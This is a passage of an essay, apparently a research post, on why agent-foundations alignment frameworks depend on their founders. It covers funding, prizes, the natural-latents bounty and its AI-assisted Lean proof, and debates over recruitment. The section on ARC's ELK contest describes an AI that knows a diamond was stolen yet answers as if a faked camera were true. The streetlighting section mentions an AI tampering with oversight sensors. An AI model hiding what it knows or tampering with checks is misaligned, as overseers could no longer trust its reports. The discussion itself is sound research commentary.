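Part of ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme pays for mathematical languages in which people, and later AI systems, could describe the world, define safe behaviour and check proofs that a system is safe. ARIA funded 22 theory projects. Universities host 16 of these, many of them with teams that already worked on category theory, probability or program verification. Two others went to independent researchers, and one, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", went to Kosoy through the organisation ALTER.

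Kosoy's presence on the list shows that a theorist outside the universities can get public money when the mathematics fits what a funder needs. ARIA wanted people who knew imprecise probability, the branch of mathematics closest to infra-Bayesianism. But ARIA now lists Kosoy's project as closed, while most of the others are still active. It gives no reason, and the project may have reached its planned end, since public grants are usually temporary too.

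The other programme is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project attracted over 800 applications from 466 institutions. Contributions from governments, companies and charities had raised its funds to £27 million. The UK government announced the first 60 awards, ranging from £50,000 to £1 million, on 20 February 2026. The largest could pay a small team for several years.

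UK AISI lists mathematics and learning theory among the funded fields, and describes three of the projects. A non-profit is designing an AI system that judges how reliable its information is, economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are applying the theory of incentives to AI, and physicists at Stanford are studying how to make training more predictable. None of the three projects builds on any of the eight frameworks. UK AISI had promised a second round for the summer, but later said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

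Public money does pay for groups, though most of them already existed. This kind of funding would suit infra-Bayesianism well if a professor of learning theory took up the theory and hired two doctoral students. They would be the first people to work on it in posts that Kosoy doesn't control. Such funding helps a founder much less if they have no university post and no colleagues to include in a proposal.

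### Does the money follow the community?

The grants might therefore be a result of founder dependence. If only one or two people work on a framework, a funder who likes it has nobody else to pay. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not seem to have a policy of preferring individuals. In 2025 it also recommended grants to two groups: $276,000 for Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory, and $220,000 for the Topos Institute, which works on applied category theory.

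Oliver Habryka, who evaluated Kosoy's 2020 application for the Long-Term Future Fund, was more excited about that grant than about any other in the round. But he had great difficulty finding AI risk researchers to be excited about. A funder in that position would probably also have funded another researcher like Kosoy.

Funders may also doubt the work. Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that it did, and chose a smaller grant partly to avoid signalling more confidence than it had. If its doubts were justified, the lack of posts was a reasonable response to research that was not going to help. Most funders don't publish their reasons for rejecting proposals, so we can't tell how many shared these doubts.

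Both explanations probably apply, and each problem makes the other worse. Habryka had not fully understood Kosoy's agenda and relied on references, including from researchers at MIRI. Open Philanthropy struggled to find qualified reviewers, then gave far more the next year, largely because of one researcher's opinion. When hardly anyone outside a founder's circle has learned a framework, a funder has few independent people to ask. The funder can then decide more easily whether to pay one person's salary for a year than whether to fund five positions for work on a theory.

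## Open problems that outsiders can work on

Another explanation for founder dependence is that founders had plenty of ideas but few problems they could hand to anyone else. Even if a funder paid for five positions in one of these frameworks, the five people would need problems to work on.

A problem is transferable if people can understand it without the originator's intuitions, can test whether they have solved it, and can expect the solution to matter to someone besides the originator. The regret bound that Appel and Kosoy improved in 2025 is an example, because a learning theorist who had never heard of infra-Bayesianism could have tried to improve it and would have known whether the attempt worked.

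Someone could spend a year on a research direction such as "work out how an agent should reason about itself" and produce a new definition, but might then have to ask the founder whether it was the right one. A problem can also be clear and still not matter much. Anyone with a computer can count the ways to factor a set, a question that came out of finite factored sets, but theorists would learn little about agents from a longer list of counts.

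In 2023, several researchers held a dialogue on LessWrong about the future of agent foundations and mostly discussed mentorship and grants. A commenter objected that nobody was looking at the technical problems. The commenter argued that all field-building, even in a field without a paradigm, depends on whether the problems are important and tractable, so researchers should first list the most important ones as specifically as possible. One participant agreed.

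The objection is reasonable but hard to meet. The commenter's own first example was a sound notion of "goals with limited scope", and the commenter couldn't yet say precisely what conditions it would have to satisfy. In a young field, turning a direction like this into a precise problem may take most of the effort.

### A $500 problem about hidden variables

The best-documented attempt to hand over a problem comes from natural latents, which Wentworth and Lorell use to translate between different agents' concepts. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations and Λ a hidden variable that may explain them. In the two-variable case, Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

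- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone tells us as much about Λ as X₁ and X₂ together, and so does X₂ alone.

Suppose we flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. X₁ is the number of heads in the first 500 flips and X₂ the number in the last 500. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because someone who knows it learns nothing about the second batch from the first. It satisfies redundancy approximately, because either batch gives a good estimate of the bias and the other improves it only a little. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* recommends the same grouping for rolls of a biased die, because a single roll gives too little information about the bias.

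Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a latent is from meeting the conditions in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. There are three errors:

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂).

Here I(A; B | C) is the number of bits that A reveals about B once we know C. The first error is for mediation and the other two are for redundancy.

This definition doesn't exclude noise. If the bias is a natural latent, so is the bias with an unrelated random number attached. Wentworth and Lorell call latents that meet this definition "stochastic". For the stricter "deterministic" kind, either observation alone must almost completely determine the latent. The two redundancy errors become H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), the bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain after seeing X₁ or X₂ respectively.

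Two coins illustrate the difference. One lands heads 95% of the time and the other 5%. We pick one at random and flip it twice, counting each flip as one observation.

| Latent | Standard | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Total, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which coin it is | Stochastic | 0 | 0.167 and 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Which coin it is | Deterministic | 0 | 0.286 and 0.286 | 0.573 |
| Result of the first flip | Deterministic | 0 | 0 and 0.453 | 0.453 |
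| A constant | Deterministic | 0.547 | 0 and 0 | 0.547 |

The coin's identity does worse under the stricter standard because one flip leaves some doubt about which coin it is. Of all the latents we could compute from the two flips, the result of the first flip has the lowest total error. Its error is about 36% higher than that of the coin's identity under the looser standard, a modest increase for a simpler kind of latent.

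Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that if a stochastic natural latent exists with errors of at most ε, then a deterministic one exists with errors of roughly ε. In *$500 Bounty Problem* (April 2025), they offered $500 for a proof that holds for large errors as well as small ones. Errors of two or three times ε would qualify, and anything much larger would be a judgement call. They might pay part of the money for a counterexample.

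A proof already existed for the case with no error. It links a value of X₁ to a value of X₂ whenever the two can occur together. Since each observation alone gives as much information about Λ as the pair does, two linked values must lead to the same beliefs about Λ, and therefore all the values in a connected block must too. The block's label can then replace Λ, and either observation is enough to determine the label.

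This proof fails for coin flips, because almost any number of heads in one batch can occur with almost any number in the other, even if only very rarely. All the values therefore belong to a single block, whose label is a constant that explains nothing.

One reader checked their understanding with 32 coins, whose biases run in equal steps from 0 to 1 and whose labels are five-digit binary numbers. One coin is flipped in two batches of 200. Neighbouring coins differ by only about six heads per batch on average, and chance alone typically shifts a nearly fair coin's count by about seven, so the last digit of the label is mostly noise. A deterministic latent might keep only the first few digits. But if we keep just the first, which says whether the bias is above or below a half, very few heads in one batch still means there will probably be few in the other. A proof along these lines would have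 to show that some cutoff always works.

The reply was that the reader had the big picture basically right. The problem was easy to transfer in the sense that the reader, who had no special access to the founders, had learned it from one post and found a sensible way to attack it.

Its importance to other people is less clear. According to a reply in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, which announced a related problem, a proof would let Wentworth and Lorell remove the messiest parts of their paper on translation, including an assumption that the two agents' latents interact only through the environment. That would be useful, but mostly to people who already use natural latents.

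### Two outsiders find the flaw

Several readers described partial approaches, but nobody claimed the money. One tried the two-coin example but could not find a construction that switched from one type of latent to the other at the right point. Another outlined an approach but thought completing it would take too much work.

After four months, Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof, with a multiple of 9, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) and closed the bounty.

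In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report that they had planned to try for the bounty in a project at Dovetail, but decided instead to study the published proof and improve its bound. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw in one step, and they spent several more days making sure. Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair it.

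Harwood and Gillen showed that the founders were wrong, and the founders had to accept it. This is good evidence that the problem did not depend on the founders' judgement. Critics can rarely settle a dispute about a research direction this way, because the founder can always reply that they have misunderstood the idea. Harwood and Gillen also stayed for a while and published further work on observations that take only two values, and Gillen has co-written a post on condensation.

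The related problem is whether, for any two variables, there is a third that captures nearly all the information they share and that they nearly determine. The question is clear, but one reader doubted that it was tractable and connected it to Gács-Körner common information, a concept from information theory. The reader then sketched a counterexample, without working out every detail, and suggested that the claim might hold only for variables with a suitable structure. If the sketch is right, anyone who tried to prove the original claim was wasting their time. But the connection to information theory at least gives people outside alignment a reason to look at the problem.

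### Larger prizes

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited outsiders to work on "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting an AI to report what it knows. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. A thief may steal the diamond and fake the camera's picture. The AI might represent the theft internally but still answer questions as a person who trusted the camera would. The problem is to train a "reporter" that gives the true answer.

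The contest tested entries against the Center's published list of counterexamples, situations in which known training strategies would produce a dishonest reporter. An entry won at least $5,000 if it handled all of them, so that the Center would need a new counterexample to defeat it. Entrants did not have to solve the whole problem, and a promising idea that was new to the Center could win up to $50,000.

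In the first round, 25 people submitted 30 proposals, and eight of them won a total of $70,000, according to the Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals by the end of the contest. The Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to the Center, but most explored approaches it had already considered. The research results were therefore mixed, but it was a good sign for transferability that many people understood the problem well enough to reach the same ideas as its originators.

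*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explains that the contest existed mostly to find potential hires for the Center, which then consisted of Christiano and Xu. The contest drew 197 proposals, and the winners included people already in the field, such as Demski. The results do not show how many entrants, if any, kept working on the problem.

By contrast, the contest for Kosoy's agenda drew only one submission, and the judges did not think it deserved the prize. In September 2022, ALTER had offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution, with a deadline more than a year away. An entry needed either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected new definition with many natural properties. Kosoy organised the contest mainly to hire people who could continue the research, and the winner was promised a fast track to a job.

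The two top prizes were the same size, so money alone can't explain why the first contest drew 197 entries and the second drew one. Entrants to the first contest could describe a training strategy in ordinary prose, and a partial advance could win. Entrants to the second usually had to learn much of the learning-theoretic agenda first, without any promise of mentoring. One commenter was excited by the prize but felt "far from good enough" to contribute. The first contest may also have had much better publicity.

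The second contest also left more to the founders' judgement. ALTER's panel had four judges, including Kosoy and Appel. Each judge could give up to 4 points and an entry needed 12, so even an entry with full marks from the other two needed at least 4 points from the founders between them. This is understandable, since few other people could have assessed the work, but it meant outsiders couldn't easily tell in advance what would win.

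An open call for good alignment research had lost momentum a few years earlier. The Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* records 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in successive rounds. The organisers mentioned a lack of prestige and the time the prize took to run. The decline suggests that most entrants stopped submitting, though they may have continued their research.

New contributors came to finite factored sets by working with Garrabrant on the paper about factored space models, not through a prize. One joint paper isn't enough to tell whether they kept working on the subject.

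### Were Kosoy's problems unclear?

Kosoy has written down many problems for other people to work on. She and Appel already saw "shovel-ready work" in infra-Bayesianism in 2020. ALTER's announcement listed eight topics, and in 2023 *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* set out the main problems, the progress so far and the research directions she knew for solving them. A lack of problems to work on therefore does not explain why outsiders stayed away.

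Many of the topics were still general research directions. One was to study "infra-Bayesian logic in general", and another was to build and analyse models of how an AI could learn human values. A few were more definite. For example, ALTER suggested studying how hard it is to compute the best behaviour for an agent with limited memory in a world where some mistakes are irreversible. Once somebody had chosen a precise version of that question, a complexity theorist could recognise an answer to it.

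Work that Kosoy could start immediately can still be hard for a stranger to begin, because the stranger may not know which result would be useful. This could explain why there was only one entry in a year, but so could the theory being hard to learn or few people caring about the answers. The $500 bounty attracted more visible attempts for a hundredth of the money, which suggests that a precise question helps, but the bounty also required less background.

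### AI systems as provers

On 11 August 2026, almost 16 months after the bounty, Lorell announced in *Redux* that the conjecture was true. He had spent about a month trying different ways of using language models to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. For any two variables with finitely many values and any latent, the theorem provides a deterministic latent, computed from the two variables, such that

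total deterministic error ≤ *C* × total stochastic error.

The same constant *C* works in every case. In Lorell's proof it is 1,771, far larger than the 2 or 3 that the bounty had asked for. Other people then used AI systems to reduce it. Suppose a latent with 32 possible values has a total stochastic error of 0.01 bits:

| Constant | Status | Deterministic error when the stochastic error is 0.01 bits |
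|---|---|---|
| 1,771 | Lorell's proof | At most 17.7 bits |
| 698 | Improvement by a reader using Fable | At most 7 bits |
| 96 | Later improvement | At most 0.96 bits |
| 1.948 | No smaller constant can work | Above 0.019 bits in the worst case |

The first two guarantees are useless here. Writing down one of 32 values takes five bits, so a constant, which explains nothing, would have an error of only about five bits. The guarantee with 96 is informative, though it still allows nearly a hundred times the original error. Before these proofs, Lorell had estimated from experiments that the best multiplier was about 1.838. A formal lower bound showed that this was too low.

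A contributor also used GPT-5.6 to prove a version for any number of variables. These results count as uptake if Wentworth and Lorell neither employed nor supervised the people who produced them, which seems likely. The results appeared in the discussion of a single post, where outsiders could build on Lorell's files and check their work by computer without having to ask him.

Other attempts show how much the formal check mattered. One person prompted Fable in the background for about two weeks and got a claimed proof of a similar result with a large constant. When asked to formalise the proof, Fable repeatedly found flaws and fixed them, and after another week the person gave up because they couldn't tell how much of it was correct. Another person had been giving the problem to AI systems to use up a weekly allowance before it reset, also without success.

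*Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* points out that a checker can still accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, because it certifies that the proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. One commenter had seen AI systems add assumptions that made the task easier. In this case, someone had formalised the conjecture by hand before Lorell's announcement, which allowed an independent check. They adapted his proof to their own version and ran it through a stricter tool, so they did not have to trust any AI output.

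### What is scarce now

This conjecture was proved in August 2026, and since then Lorell and the commenters have mostly wanted to understand it. Lorell did not write the argument out in prose and had not studied carefully how it works. When a reader asked whether the problem had been so difficult because some theory was missing or because the conjecture was unnatural, Lorell had no idea, but he hoped a simpler proof would help. The commenter who had given up on Fable promised to spend as long as necessary understanding a proof with a small constant. Another commenter expected that if the true constant were 2, a proof with a constant of 500 would rely on mechanisms that reveal little about the problem.

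People also had to decide which theorem was worth proving. The reader who reduced the constant to 698 disliked comparing sums of errors, because a sum allows one error to rise while another falls. They wanted a version of the theorem in which the deterministic latent has no more mediation error than the original.

Another commenter posted a counterexample, produced by Claude Opus 5, that uses the two coins above. The latent reveals the first flip a tenth of the time and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.9 × 0.547 = 0.492 bits, and its total redundancy error is 0.1 × 0.453 = 0.045 bits. A constant latent has too much mediation error, at 0.547 bits. Any other latent computed from the flips has at least 0.453 bits of redundancy error, ten times as much as the original latent. If the original reveals the flip less often, this ratio grows without limit.

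The reader accepted this and began looking for a weaker version. Claude had also suggested a different strengthening, which would multiply the mediation error by an adjustable weight. So Claude helped formulate the next problem as well as helping with proofs, though a person still decided which formulation was worth pursuing. The reader doubted that the whole problem was particularly important for research on natural abstractions, despite having used many tokens on it.

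Resolution, a non-profit founded in 2026 by researchers from UK AISI and Timaeus, holds that good judgement is scarcer than mathematical ability. Its founders cite the recent refutation of the Erdős unit distance conjecture as evidence of what frontier models can do in mathematics. But they argue that choosing which theorems to prove takes tacit knowledge, and that current models have less of it than the best human researchers. They also think that finding good definitions may be the hardest part. The founders have an interest in this view because they are raising money for an organisation built around human research taste, but Lorell's experience fits it fairly well.

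If they are right, founders can get more help by turning their ideas into precise conjectures. Resolution's founders report that research on heuristic arguments is already producing conjectures in complexity theory that others in that field might settle. Such problems could make a framework less dependent on its founder for results, though the founder would still choose the questions. The commenter who posted Claude's counterexample said the mathematics was "above my head". They made a useful contribution without learning the theory, so they still could not carry it on.

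## Originators who prefer research to recruitment

Founders may themselves be part of the cause. Someone with clear problems to hand out and money for students may still prefer to spend the day proving theorems. This explanation has three premises:

1. People who start frameworks tend to follow their own judgement.
2. Teaching and recruiting take time from their research.
3. People around them give more credit for a new agenda than for joining an old one.

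If all three are true, newcomers who stay become founders too, and each framework has few people besides its founder. In the growth model, with the same invented numbers and with everyone who stays teaching from the next year, the field has 269 people after ten years. If half of those who stay join their teacher's framework, the original framework has 24 people. If only a tenth join and the rest start their own, it has two, including the founder, and the field has more than 240 frameworks. So agent foundations could grow quickly while every framework remained as dependent on its founder as before.

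### Advice to strike out alone

In 2021 Wentworth, who expected to make about $90,000 that year as an independent researcher, wrote a guide for people who wanted to work independently too. He told them not to expect a standard template and to work out their own research agenda. He was fairly sure the existing approaches were not enough, so he thought the field needed people who weren't committed to its senior researchers' strategies.

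Funding encouraged this too. According to Wentworth, the main way for a newcomer to get a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund was to write up their own strategy, including the intuitions behind it and why the problems it addressed were central. Someone who only wanted to prove the next theorem in another person's framework would have had less to write about.

Wentworth said, however, that explaining ideas to people with different tools was a central part of the job, because nobody could assume a shared paradigm. He also acknowledged that some people enter the field through a mentor or an employer.

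Steven Byrnes, who works on how a brain-like AI might behave, described in a comment how he got started. In 2019 he hoped to make minor contributions, such as helpful comments on other people's posts. He had some original ideas, which turned out to be bad, and then some better ones. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected his application, but a few months later another funder offered him a grant to work on his own ideas full-time. So even someone who sets out to help with other people's research may end up with his own agenda.

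Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the originators of logical induction, goes further than Wentworth. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025), he tells newcomers to study what others have learned but to defer to them as little as possible. He worries most about background assumptions, because people can work under a wrong one for years before questioning it. He recommends a few of Yudkowsky's writings and suggests not reading much more, since nobody has written a list of the right problems. He advises newcomers instead to invent complete proposals for safe AI and find out why each one fails, and to do this five or ten times as often as they otherwise would.

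Benson-Tilsen advises mentors to keep their guidance abstract, like a climbing coach who suggests trying more varied moves instead of saying where to put a foot. A student taught this way may learn to think very well, but has little reason to continue the mentor's work. Benson-Tilsen also complains that when researchers share what they have learned, "other people do not build on that". His advice probably contributes to this, although he warns that people often avoid hearing a lesson from someone in the field by questioning the easiest assumption they can find.

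Benson-Tilsen has spent about a decade on the problem and has mentored several people, with what he calls unknown success. In the comments, he compared most agent foundations work to mathematicians "screwing around" in ancient Greece when the task is to reach the moon. He thought the research was healthy and would eventually lead to something like calculus, but only after a very long time. Founders who think this way have little reason to recruit for the theories they helped start.

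### An incubator for founders

In 2022 Adam Shimi set up Refine, a three-month paid fellowship in London hosted by the AI company Conjecture, to produce new founders. Shimi thought existing training programmes relied too much on apprenticeship, and aimed to create researchers who, like Wentworth, Christiano and Kosoy, had "their own radically different agendas".

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored Refine's result as zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an agenda, a fourth had found an opportunity to help build the field, and the fifth needed to learn more before working on alignment.

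Shimi blamed the programme's design. Advertising on the usual websites had attracted similar people and had no chance of reaching a linguist or a sociologist. Some participants needed to get better at generating ideas, changing their minds or coping with independent work. Shimi had also spent much of the programme discussing a few of Conjecture's own ideas and giving feedback, when exercises and a survey of existing research would have helped more.

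The participants still published about 25 posts, and all of them said they would highly recommend the programme. Shimi judged it only weeks after it ended, and a new framework can take years. But if five people selected and paid to found agendas could not do so in three months, most ordinary newcomers are unlikely to become founders. Only seventeen people set out the eight frameworks in ten years. Newcomers who don't join a framework mostly do something other than found their own.

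Shimi then decided not to run Refine again, partly because other programmes were training researchers well and partly because Shimi wanted to return to research on how to approach alignment, which seemed more neglected. Shimi had also come to suspect that training new researchers mainly passes the hard questions on to the next generation. This is good evidence for the second premise, because Shimi had the programme and the students but thought research was a better use of time.

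By contrast, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was connected with Refine, later helped to organise the first Iliad conference and write its course materials. The AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* page lists a post by Gietelink Oldenziel from one of the programme's writing days. Refine was an incubator for founders, but it may have done more for the existing frameworks by helping to train someone who would teach them.

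### MIRI stops publishing by default

MIRI made a similar choice as an institution. In *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares announced that most new results would stay inside MIRI unless someone specifically decided to release them. MIRI had begun a second line of research, which involved writing software to test its ideas, and would not describe the technical details.

One reason Soares gave was that MIRI's researchers were in a hurry and could work faster if they spent less time on exposition. Another was their worry that insights about alignment might help others build more powerful AI. He argued that a discovery like interval arithmetic, which tracks the error in a calculation, is safe to publish because it makes results more reliable but doesn't speed up ordinary computation. Probability theory was also harmless in itself, but later researchers used it to develop machine learning. Researchers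 can't easily tell in advance which kind of discovery they have made. Soares added that researchers had reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where they could have an idea first and worry about its dangers later.

Soares also argued that early ideas are of little use to outsiders. Michael Faraday understood a great deal about electromagnetism but could express it only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell later turned into a few equations. Soares thought MIRI's work was still at the stage of Faraday's notes, and that most scientists could wait for the equivalent of Maxwell's equations. He added that people working alone or in isolated places have often done early scientific work, perhaps because they don't have to keep translating their ideas into everyone else's language.

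The example also supports the opposite conclusion. Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday's work, and under a policy like MIRI's he would have had to join Faraday's laboratory before he could read it. Keeping early ideas private spares most scientists a tedious read, but it also hides the ideas from the one outsider who might have improved them.

Soares acknowledged that MIRI would get less feedback and would find it harder to raise money and to attract and evaluate researchers. It planned to work hard on recruitment but expected to feel the full effect of most of the other problems. He also said MIRI was not trying to build the field, because he thought most people concerned about advanced AI were already doing some kind of outreach.

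MIRI put research ahead of exposition, but that policy can't explain much of the eight frameworks' dependence on their founders, because MIRI kept publishing some of its work, including Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and finite factored sets.

Soares's description of MIRI's earlier hiring may matter more. He said MIRI had needed an unusual type of mathematician whose research taste was extremely close to its own, and he thought the new software work could use a wider range of people. If few mathematicians share a founder's taste, even an enthusiastic recruiter will struggle to find them.

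### Founders who did recruit

Several originators put a lot of effort into recruiting. In 2018, Garrabrant published exercises on fixed points (inputs that a function leaves unchanged) to help people develop intuitions for MIRI's problems. MIRI aimed to hire ten research staff over 2018 and 2019, and had added two by late 2018. Christiano, Wentworth and Lorell offered prizes, and Kosoy lectured, mentored and tried to start her own programme.

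Kosoy made a great effort to recruit for infra-Bayesianism, but it still has few independent researchers. If reluctance to recruit were the main reason frameworks stay tied to their founders, hers should be among the least dependent of the eight. Perhaps her recruiting came too late or would have worked with more money. But the second premise fits Shimi and MIRI's leaders in 2018 much better than it fits her.

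Some of this recruitment could add staff but not uptake, since MIRI wanted employees and Christiano's contest was partly a search for them.

### Wentworth's postmortem

Wentworth had hoped that alignment would acquire a paradigm and then progress much faster. By December 2024 he had nearly given up that hope. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), he compares most of the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He apologises to the researchers he criticises and links to other essays for the argument that their work misses the real problem.

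Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, with a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem from Christiano's contest. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue so that a person can judge the answer. He produces small but tangible results and gets more funding, but in Wentworth's view he has not solved any important part of the problem.

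The effect can be very strong even if nobody intends it. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and funders renew only those with a visible result. If 20% of the people on hard problems and 80% of those on easy ones have a result in each round, we would expect about 26 people to be left on the easy problems after three rounds and fewer than one on the hard ones. The people still working on hard theory would mostly be those who didn't need encouragement, such as the founders.

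Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation. Another imaginary newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether she could do without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Wentworth calls this "flinching away" and says she justifies it afterwards, perhaps by saying that she is making a simplifying assumption or that future AI systems will solve the harder version. Arguing her out of one justification doesn't help, because she will find another.

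He thinks people flinch less if they can see a way to start, and that seeing one takes about the skill of a physics postdoc. He does not require a PhD and has only an undergraduate degree himself. He had tried to train people without that level of skill and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. So he wants the field to recruit physicists instead of relying on student clubs, and to let them form a community mostly separate from the rest of alignment.

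This is a better account of where newcomers go than the original argument. Alice leaves instead of founding a rival framework, and the founder is still the only person working on the theory she was learning.

The comments include an example of the third premise. A doctoral student in physics offered to be "an underpaid gopher to someone with grand theoretical ambitions" while learning enough to have ideas. Wentworth wanted people like this, and the student might have joined an existing framework. One commenter advised the student not to let the existing field influence them too much and to think about the problems of minds and AI from scratch. Others recommended the MATS training programme, but nobody in that exchange suggested a particular founder who needed help.

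### Avoidance or good sense?

The alignment researcher Thomas Kwa wrote the most detailed reply. He thought much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a sensible preference for problems people could solve. Two of Carol's excuses, adding an assumption and trying an easier version first, are standard methods in mathematics. Kwa accepted that somebody must eventually solve the hard version. But "we have no idea what is going on inside these networks" describes a lack of knowledge, which someone must turn into a definite problem before a researcher can start work.

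Kwa also pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so most of them must be wrong. Someone who refuses to flinch may then spend years on the wrong problem, and Kwa guessed that this had historically done as much harm as streetlighting. For example, Kwa believed that decision theory had once taken up about 30% of alignment researchers' time, though this was a rough figure and Kwa invited corrections. Kwa had also understood that MIRI concentrated on decision theory partly because it was the problem MIRI could best hire for, which would itself be a form of streetlighting.

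Ryan Kidd of MATS responded to Wentworth's account of recruitment by reporting that undergraduates had made up only about 20% of MATS participants over roughly the last four programmes, and that about half were working professionals. Kwa concluded that if MATS already trains many people with physics doctorates and the field is still streetlighting, recruiting more of them won't fix it. Kwa would instead change the incentives, for example by paying more to researchers whose progress is hard for outsiders to see.

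A recruiter in France had organised a symposium on corrigibility for medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad and students of the École normale supérieure. The people who later did well in the field mostly came from outside this group. They were highly motivated, already knew the arguments about AI risk and shared their work online. The medallists may have been too young for this to be a fair test of Wentworth's proposal. Another commenter thought the rare quality was a willingness to stay confused for years. Wentworth replied that he had mentioned physicists mainly because they know so much applied mathematics, which helps them spot useful analogies. He added that a motivated person could learn most of that mathematics alone.

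Even some of Wentworth's allies worried about the separate community. Gietelink Oldenziel, whose conference he had praised, thought Wentworth's blanket dismissals were unfair and would make it harder to win support for theory. Gietelink Oldenziel also quoted Adam Shai, who warned critics of mainstream research against becoming permanent outsiders who say interesting things but make no real progress. A separate community might protect newcomers from the pull of easier work, but its members would have fewer chances to interest anyone else in their frameworks.

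Wentworth changed his position somewhat under questioning. One commenter argued that most work in any field is poor, and that many academics had dismissed early language models that turned out to be important. Wentworth agreed that interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, could plausibly solve the core problems given ten times as much time.

About a year later, LessWrong's users reviewed the essay along with other posts from 2024. Kwa gave it −4 points and wrote that it was mostly a complaint that other researchers had different tastes. A second reviewer called the essay "armchair psychologizing". A third gave it +4 for its description of streetlighting, but thought people could also do excellent alignment research by following their curiosity. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* named Kwa's review one of the most interesting of the year.

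Both sides could be partly right about founder dependence. Alice may be sensible to leave if the framework is a dead end, but the framework still loses a researcher. Kwa's point gives founders another reason to write problems that other researchers can take over, since finishing a piece in a few months gives Alice something to show a funder.

### The case for many bets

Some researchers think having so many separate agendas is healthy for the field. In their 2023 dialogue on agent foundations, Nora Ammann, Matt MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel all wanted a broad range of specific bets. Ammann argued that agency is messy and every theory has to leave something out. Nobody knows yet which details are safe to ignore, so theories that ignore different ones can correct each other. Ammann added that this works only if people have places to bring the different approaches together.

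Gietelink Oldenziel argued that much scientific progress comes from "pockets of deep expertise", small groups that build up very specific knowledge over a long time. Outsiders find their work hard to judge. A group that has solved three parts of a question but is stuck on the fourth has no answer to show. Some groups that look like this are wasting their time, and a few are frauds. Gietelink Oldenziel therefore wanted funders to behave like venture capitalists and back many such groups in the hope that a few would succeed.

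They also discussed how to bring in more people. MacDermott proposed reversing the usual training programme. Many junior people have read a lot about alignment but have no mentor, while many senior academics have relevant expertise but know little about alignment. A junior person could assist an expert in, say, information theory, and together they could look for a connection to alignment. The assistant would also know the standard objections, and might stop a busy professor from building a research programme on an idea with a well-known flaw. Ammann liked the general direction but would rely more on workshops and personal contacts than on junior assistants.

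Gietelink Oldenziel thought ideas would attract academics more than money. They would want to know that a problem is interesting and that they can make progress on it with their own methods. This makes them hard to recruit into someone else's framework, which comes with its own methods. MacDermott expected that a successful pair might develop a new research agenda, so the proposal would add to the number of frameworks. But a professor with doctoral students and colleagues could give a new framework several researchers from the start.

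### How many people does a bet need?

The best defence of founder dependence is that it lets the field pursue many theories at once. If everyone had worked on the first plausible theory of agents and it had been wrong, they might have lost a decade. The field loses less when one of several small, separate groups fails, and an assumption is easier to question when only two people share it.

How good this defence is depends on how many people a framework needs. Suppose there are eight researchers and each framework has an independent 10% chance of being the right one:

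| Arrangement | Chance that at least one framework is right |
|---|---|
| Eight people working alone | 57% |
| Four pairs | 34% |
| Two groups of four | 19% |
| One group of eight | 10% |

If one person can develop a framework, eight researchers should each work alone. If it takes four, all eight will fail alone even when one of them has the right idea, and two groups of four are the best choice. These numbers are only an illustration, and real frameworks share so many assumptions that they might all fail together. But the example shows that the value of having many frameworks doesn't by itself justify having only one person work on each.

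In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares argues that theoretical work is hard to divide among many people because each step depends on the concepts found before it. In the worst case, finishing a framework might take a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of it. If that is right, founders should start teaching long before they are sure of their definitions. Waiting does more harm the sooner powerful AI arrives, and many of these founders expect it soon.

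A founder who works alone has nobody else to find mistakes. Even Wentworth and Lorell, who work as a pair, needed outsiders to find the flaw in their proof.

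## Whether the frameworks themselves are the reason

Capable researchers may have looked at these frameworks and decided that they weren't worth adopting. If so, better courses and more grants would mostly help other people reach the same conclusion sooner. The explanations so far assume instead that more people would have adopted the frameworks with better teaching, funding or clearer problems to work on.

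Critics have given several reasons not to work on these frameworks. Some doubt that there is a general theory of agents to find. Some results may repeat existing mathematics. And if researchers can't check the theories against real AI systems, they can't tell which ones are good.

### Is there a general theory to find?

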